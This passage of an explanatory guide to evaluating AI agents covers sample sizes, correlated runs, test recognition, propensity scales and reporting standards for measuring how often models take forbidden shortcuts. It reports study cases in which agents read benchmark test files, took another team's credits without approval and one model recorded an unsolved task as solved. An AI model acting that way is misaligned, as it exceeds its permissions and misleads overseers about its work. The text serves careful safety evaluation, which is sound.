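The strong model's rate on the same mix is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.25%, which lies inside that range. The weak model is safer than the strong model if its open rate is below 9.5% and less safe if it is above 9.5%. More closed runs can't determine which is the case.

Statistical software may produce an answer anyway. A regression without the interaction term assumes that a shortcut multiplies both models' odds by the same factor. It would give the weak model a rate of about 18% in open environments and 9.6% on the mix, even though that model had no open runs.

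Even a few open runs can greatly improve the estimate of the weak model's rate. If it acts unsafely in 10 of 50 open runs, the 95% confidence interval for its open rate is about 11% to 33%. If we treat its closed rate as known, its rate on the mix is between about 6% and 17%. The lower figure is still above the strong model's 5.25%, but the evaluator would also need to allow for uncertainty in the strong model's rates.

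### 7. Decide how many runs to make

The evaluator should do this calculation before the main runs, using rates from a pilot. To distinguish two rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance that the study detects a difference of that size if it exists. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 runs per model. If the rates refer to open environments, each model needs about 430 open runs, plus the sealed runs.

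Many studies are much smaller. When Roth and colleagues warned agents that the environment might contain a vulnerability, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 14 of 88 runs (15.9%) and GLM-5.2 in 22 of 88 (25.0%). If the runs were independent, two models with the same true rate would show a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Reliably detecting a real gap of that size would take about 300 runs per model. Even zero hacks in 89 runs is compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

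Runs that share a task provide less information than independent ones. If each task gets k runs and the correlation between runs on the same task is ρ, the evaluator needs to multiply the total by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.2, running each task ten times raises the number of runs required from 430 to about 1,200. Running each task twice raises it only to about 520, but requires 260 tasks instead of 120. New tasks therefore usually add more information than repeated runs, though they cost more to build. The increase is smaller if both models run the same tasks, because a task that leads both to take shortcuts equally often has little effect on the difference between them.

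A pilot study can supply the correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how repeatable agents' scores are by comparing the variation among repeated runs with the variation between groups of runs. It reports one figure for all runs and another for only the runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, because selecting runs by their outcome can bias the result.

Accounting for runs that share a task can make a confidence interval much wider. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took shortcuts in 17.0% of runs and eight other models in 2.2%, a gap of 14.8 points. Treating all 1,680 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 points. But the runs covered only seven tasks, and resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points.

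### When a planted shortcut looks like a test

A planted shortcut may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Roth and colleagues' benchmark has an "admin" folder whose files, according to a note inside it, are used to validate benchmark tasks. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, or may decide that the files are part of the exercise. If the strong model recognises tests more often than the weak one, the comparison is biased even if their environments are identical.

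The note also explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The monitors recorded this as a hack, but a reader might see it as an honest mistake about what was allowed. A clear rule against using the files would remove that doubt, but would also draw attention to them.

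*Instrumental Choices* instead starts from ordinary office and engineering problems in which the shortcut is a tool that a real workplace might have. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is short. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval from the finance department. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, but the agent can find its options in policies, logs and state files.

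Each of the seven tasks has an ordinary baseline and seven variations, most of which change one thing about it. Ten models ran every version of each task three times, which gives 210 runs per version across the seven tasks. The table shows how many of these runs included the shortcut. The paper gives the first and last counts, and the others follow from its total and the differences it reports.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
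|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| Agent told that it is being observed | 6 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | 14 |
| Stakes raised to critical | 4 |
| Critical stakes, plus a threat to the agent's existence | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Honest route blocked | 37 |

Comparing the versions shows which change affects use of the shortcut. Permission alone doesn't explain the 17 cases, because agents almost never used the shortcut when it was permitted but no longer helped. Dramatic language had almost no effect, so an evaluator can leave it out to make the test less conspicuous. A violation rate should exclude the two versions that permit the shortcut, since using it there breaks no rule.

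Task completion and shortcut use have separate scores, so a run can count as an honest failure. When the official route was blocked and the budget was still 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and recorded the problem as solved. In a follow-up on three blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect.

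Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and 10 of those runs didn't include the shortcut. The researchers can't tell how often a model suspected a test without mentioning it. In two of the 86 positive cases, the automatic detector apparently mistook a command that reads a file for an attempt to write one.

For a capability-matched comparison, the main gap in this design is that its tasks are either very easy or impossible to complete honestly. Agents completed 98.9% of the tasks when the honest route was open, and none could succeed by that route when it was blocked. An evaluator could keep the benchmark's baseline and variations and add harder versions of the honest work.

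### Placing models and tasks on one scale

The regression describes only how each model behaves in the environments tested. A more ambitious approach is to estimate a tendency that would also predict behaviour in new environments. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues attempt this with the model described earlier, which gives each AI system a propensity θ and each task a range. Their model is called bilogistic because it multiplies two logistic curves, one for each end of the range. If only one end matters, it reduces to the ordinary logistic curve that testers use for ability.

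Multiplying two curves creates a technical problem. With a slope of 1 and a range from −1 to 1, success would peak at only 53%, even for a model exactly in the middle. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by making the curves steeper when the range is narrow and rescaling them. If r is half the width of the range and a is the original slope, the new slope and the scaling factor are

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

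A = 1 ÷ σ(a′r)²

For the same range, a model at θ = 0 now succeeds every time, one at the upper limit of 1 about 57% of the time, and one at 2 about 7% of the time. To estimate θ, the researchers run the model on many questions with known ranges and find the value that makes its successes and failures most likely.

They tested the method by instructing models to lean towards or away from a tendency in seven steps. In most cases, the estimates closely followed the instructions. They then predicted which questions models would get right on six existing benchmarks, using the abilities each question demands, with and without its propensity ranges. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding the propensity ranges raised this chance slightly, by 1.9 percentage points, on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, where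 forecasts are most useful, and made no significant difference on familiar ones.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extended the approach from four tendencies to 28, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and need for power. They released 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with a range on a scale from −3 to +3. One language model wrote each question to fit an intended range, and another judged the question's range without seeing the intended one. The intended and judged ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%.

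This agreement shows that the questions are fairly consistent with their scoring guides, but not that they measure real tendencies. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities. None of the 28 propensities is a tendency to cheat, and two that seem related, conscientiousness and conformity, have the fewest questions (72 and 48). Both papers leave the study of agents to future research.

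If the approach works for agents, evaluators could compare models that attempted different tasks, as long as they knew where each task lay on the scale. They would first need a guide for scoring how willing a model must be to break rules before it takes each shortcut. Until someone builds and tests such a guide, comparisons based on shared tasks and overlapping environments are more dependable.

### What a report must disclose

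Missing details limit how others can use a result. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. When a study left out details such as the conditions of a test or the number of attempts allowed, they kept only a narrower claim without the numbers. They also avoided comparing figures from studies whose methods measured different things. To let readers judge whether a difference comes from the models or the tasks, a report should include:

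- The question it answers, disposition or expected harm, and the mix of environments behind any overall rate.
- The exact model versions, harness, instructions, permissions, and limits on time and steps.
- How the evaluator chose each model's tasks, the honest success rate each model reached, and how cheated runs entered the calculation.
- The kinds of shortcut in each model's set, how many tasks had each kind, and whether the instructions forbade them.
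- Which actions counted as unsafe, whether failed attempts counted, examples of borderline cases, and how often the detector was wrong when people checked it.
- How often agents noticed and used the shortcuts, with unclear cases counted both ways.
- The number of tasks as well as runs, and confidence intervals that allow for runs sharing a task.
- Any signs that the models recognised the test, and whether the result changes without those runs.
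- The number of runs and unsafe runs for each model in open and sealed environments at each level of difficulty, including cells with no runs.

The last item is the most useful to other evaluators because it lets them recalculate the comparison for their own mix of tasks and see which parts of it have no data.
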